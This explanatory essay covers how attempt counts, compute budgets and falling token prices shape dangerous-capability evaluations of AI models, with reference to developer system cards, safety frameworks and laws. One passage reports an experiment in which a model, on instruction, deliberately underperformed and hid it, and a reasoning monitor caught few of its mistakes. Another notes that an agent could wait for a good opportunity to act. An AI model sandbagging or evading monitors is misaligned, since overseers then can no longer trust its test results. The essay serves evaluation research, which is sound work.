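The single-attempt rate can also be too low, because an agent may be able to wait for a good opportunity. Suppose it would succeed half the time on one opportunity in fifty and never on the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but if it can recognise the good opportunity and ignore the rest, its one attempt has a 50% chance of success. The agent is then selecting among situations before it acts. An evaluator should therefore test whether it can tell good opportunities from bad ones, as well as averaging its results.

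The number of copies of an agent also matters. A developer who runs an agent a million times should expect about ten cases of anything that happens once in 100,000 runs, even if each copy gets only one attempt. Forecasts of rare behaviour, like those by Jones and colleagues, are meant for this problem.

For research, the relevant cost includes checking the model's results. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers for up to five times the human cost. Suppose a person would charge $200 for a task, so the limit is $1,000. A model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, at $10 each. If a program checks the results for free, an accepted result costs $100 on average, which is within the limit. If a researcher has to check each attempt at a cost of $100, the average is $1,100, which exceeds it.

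### What developers report

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what seven AI companies had published about dangerous-capability tests. For cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic reported the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts, while OpenAI used 12 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 79% under Anthropic's rule and 46% under OpenAI's, so readers couldn't compare the companies' scores directly.

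OpenAI often allowed a single attempt in tests of self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. For multiple-choice biology questions, it used the consensus of 32 answers, which was sensible because coverage rewards guessing on such questions. Anthropic allowed five attempts on a virology test with long answers.

A single-attempt score is harder to justify for self-improvement. A company can test several versions of a proposed improvement to its software and keep the fastest, so a single-attempt score may understate what the model could contribute. This score better suits work that a researcher would have to check by hand.

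Both companies tested versions of their models without the usual safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Neither reported fine-tuning a model for particular dangerous tasks. The institute found no mention by Google DeepMind or Meta of repeated attempts or special tools, and it found no tests from the other three companies.

OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, gives more detail. It describes different rules for different tests:

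| Test | Rule for attempts | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, on known flaws in a browser engine | Five attempts per flaw, with partial successes pooled | Coverage, with partial credit |
| SRE-Bench, on analysing programs without their source code | One attempt, and four attempts with their tokens added up | Single-attempt rate and coverage |
| ExploitGym, on known flaws in several kinds of software | Success plotted against output tokens, up to a cap | Performance at each budget |
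| MLE-Bench Revised, on machine-learning contests | Up to three submissions, with the hidden test score after each | Performance with oracle feedback |

ExploitBench gives a model five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt takes full control of the program, the model earns full marks for that flaw. Otherwise, it earns credit for each of the 16 steps that at least one attempt demonstrates. Two attempts that each demonstrate six steps, with no overlap, would earn credit for 12, even though neither did more than six. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but that doesn't show how often a single attempt would have worked. OpenAI also suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training.

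SRE-Bench is more informative because OpenAI reports both rates and counts the tokens used in all four attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens. Someone misusing the model on a fixed budget would therefore gain more than you would expect from the two percentages alone.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the higher of its two danger levels, for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and writing working attacks on them without human intervention. To test whether the model could work without human intervention, OpenAI's experts gave it a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without contributing ideas. It could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the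 task.

The model broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

These trials match the threshold better than a benchmark score does, because the targets were real and people did very little selecting. But the threshold requires "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many targets the experts tried or how many tokens the model used. In Irregular's test of real software and hardware, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, but none of the successful attacks was on a fully hardened target, which is evidence against broad success. The rating is still reasonable as a precaution, because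 success against two hardened targets is hard to dismiss, but the published evidence doesn't show how often the model would succeed on others.

The number of attempts can also matter when a model falls short of a threshold. In a test on 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, GPT-6 Astra solved 32 (78%), which was below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High self-improvement ability. If it had a 10% chance of solving each of the other nine on any further attempt, ten more attempts at each would solve about six and raise the score to 93%. Evaluators should therefore specify the number of attempts when they set a pass mark.

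More attempts don't help if the model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it deliberately underperforms in ordinary tests. But the model's ability to hide deliberate mistakes weakens any argument that rests on repeated failures.

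OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests that informed each threshold decision from those it lists as additional information, which makes it easier to see which scores mattered. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), Astra reached the High level that its predecessor had missed, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

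### What frameworks and laws specify

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) favours testing the whole system. It says evaluations should aim to approximate the full capability that the assumed adversary could extract from the model. Evaluators should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They should also test with the access that misusers will have, which includes fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights.

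The framework's sections on measurement don't specify a number of attempts or a compute budget. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the document doesn't discuss the details of its capability evaluations. OpenAI can therefore choose a suitable rule for each test, but it can also change the rule between models without changing its policy. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, because better methods may appear later.

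Anthropic leaves even more open. It says in its policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy describes the actors and, for research, the acceptable cost, but sets no number of attempts in either its thresholds or its rules for risk reports. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets the research threshold if it plausibly comes from automation. This test avoids the choice between coverage and the single-attempt rate because it looks at what people and models achieve together. However, Anthropic may have to wait for the acceleration to happen before it can measure it, although the policy also allows it to act on a forecast.

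Developers have left simple forms of selection out of their evaluations before. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n sampling, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

Laws now require some of this planning. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to the voluntary frameworks that companies wrote first. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor repeating a capability test will need to know how many attempts the developer allowed and how it chose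 among them.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to basing tests on what misusers could do. Under the code, developers should get as much out of a model in testing as realistic misusers could, using methods that include test-time compute, scaffolding and fine-tuning.

Companies provide much of the detail in the documents they write to satisfy these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document, written for both SB 53 and the EU code. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For loss of control, its levels refer to what a model can "reliably" do, including evading detection. That wording suggests measuring success on a single attempt, which is appropriate for an agent that may have only one chance.

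OpenAI does not develop a threshold for manipulation in this document, and argues that monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing before release. That is plausible for influence campaigns, because their effect depends on real accounts and audiences that a laboratory can't easily reproduce. But monitoring helps only while the model runs on the developer's servers, and some harm may occur before it detects a campaign.

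Laws also use training compute as a cruder threshold for deciding which models need attention. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. One advantage of such limits is that a developer knows the figure before any evaluation. But a developer can improve a system's performance after training by giving the model more attempts or longer runs, which leaves the training figure unchanged. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* therefore warns that compute thresholds may become less useful for triggering scrutiny and safeguards.

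### Noam Brown's proposal

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, proposes evaluating models by plotting their performance against compute. He wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use".

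Under this proposal, a system card would show how a model's success on a dangerous task rises with the budget, and a reader could look up the success rate for a particular misuser's budget, such as a student's $100 or a criminal group's $1 million. The evaluator would still need to say whether the budget pays for one long run or many short ones, and what selects the result.

High budgets can make evaluations expensive, though AISI's security runs cost far less than Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts on mathematical conjectures. Evaluations cost the most when an expert or a laboratory must judge each result. A misuser would also struggle to check many attempts at those tasks, so evaluators may need fewer points on the curve.

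A developer can avoid some of the expense by assuming that a model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI has sometimes done when it couldn't rule this out. The developer then has to provide the stronger safeguards without knowing whether they are necessary, and they will block some legitimate users' work. This approach makes sense when the safeguards already exist from an earlier model. It is less attractive at the Critical level, where the safeguards may require delaying the model's development.

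Testing at high budgets may also delay releases or tempt a developer to rush. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its deadline, which gave its teams time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid hurried work. The computing needn't take long. GPT-6 Astra's attack on the browser took 41 hours in all, and a developer can run many such trials at once. OpenAI says that protecting the model took much longer and delayed parts of its development and release over several weeks.

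Deciding where to stop is harder, because a curve may still be rising at the largest budget anyone has tried. AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing software. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models couldn't. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking where more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets.

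Evaluators don't always need to wait for the curve to flatten. If the threshold concerns a particular kind of actor, they can stop at the largest budget that actor could plausibly spend, with some margin for error. For example, if a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt costs $100, a success costs $1 million on average. Most novices couldn't afford that, but the well-funded team in Anthropic's policy could, so the same curve could support different decisions at the two thresholds. An actor's budget is itself a guess, though, and a government has far more to spend than a novice or such a team.

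Critics could object that almost any capable model will look dangerous with a large enough budget, even if nobody would spend that much. Brown's word "realistic" partly answers this objection. The evaluator should also ask what else the misuser could buy with the money. If a specialist would do the same work for $200,000, a model that needs $1 million may add little risk, unless no specialist is willing to help. OpenAI makes a related comparison when it decides which kinds of capability to track. The harm must be one that couldn't be achieved with older tools at that scale, by that actor, "or for that cost".

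### Falling prices

Whether a model is dangerous at a given budget can change after its release, even if nobody changes the model. Suppose a misuser has $500 and the model succeeds on 1% of attempts. The table shows what happens as the price of an attempt falls, first when checking is free and then when each check costs $20.

| Price per attempt | Attempts, free checks | Chance of success | Attempts, $20 checks | Chance of success |
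|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 | 10% | 7 | 7% |
| $5 | 100 | 63% | 20 | 18% |
| $0.50 | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 24 | 21% |

If a developer had set its threshold at a 50% chance of success and checks were free, the model would cross it once the price of an attempt fell to about $7. With $20 checks it would never cross, because even if attempts were free, the misuser could afford only 25 checks, which would give a 22% chance. Cheaper attempts are therefore most dangerous in areas such as software, where checking is also cheap, and would help much less if the misuser's main expense were laboratory work.

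When tokens get cheaper, the same budget also buys longer runs, which can solve tasks that no number of short runs would have solved. AISI warns that capabilities too expensive to use today may become accessible as the cost per token falls.

New models can also lower the cost by using fewer tokens. Irregular estimated that a successful solution by GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as one by GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. A developer would normally test a new model before releasing it, but may not retest an old one when its price is cut.

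OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when the company significantly changes how it offers an existing model, if the previous report no longer reasonably applies. A large price cut could qualify, but it isn't among the framework's examples, which are fine-tuning, released weights and important new features. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. These reports give it a more regular opportunity to recalculate how many attempts each kind of misuser can afford.

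A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond to a price change by adding safeguards or restricting access. If it has released the weights, it can't withdraw copies already downloaded. Before releasing them, it should therefore test the model with as many attempts as misusers are likely to be able to afford several years later, when the same money will probably buy many more.
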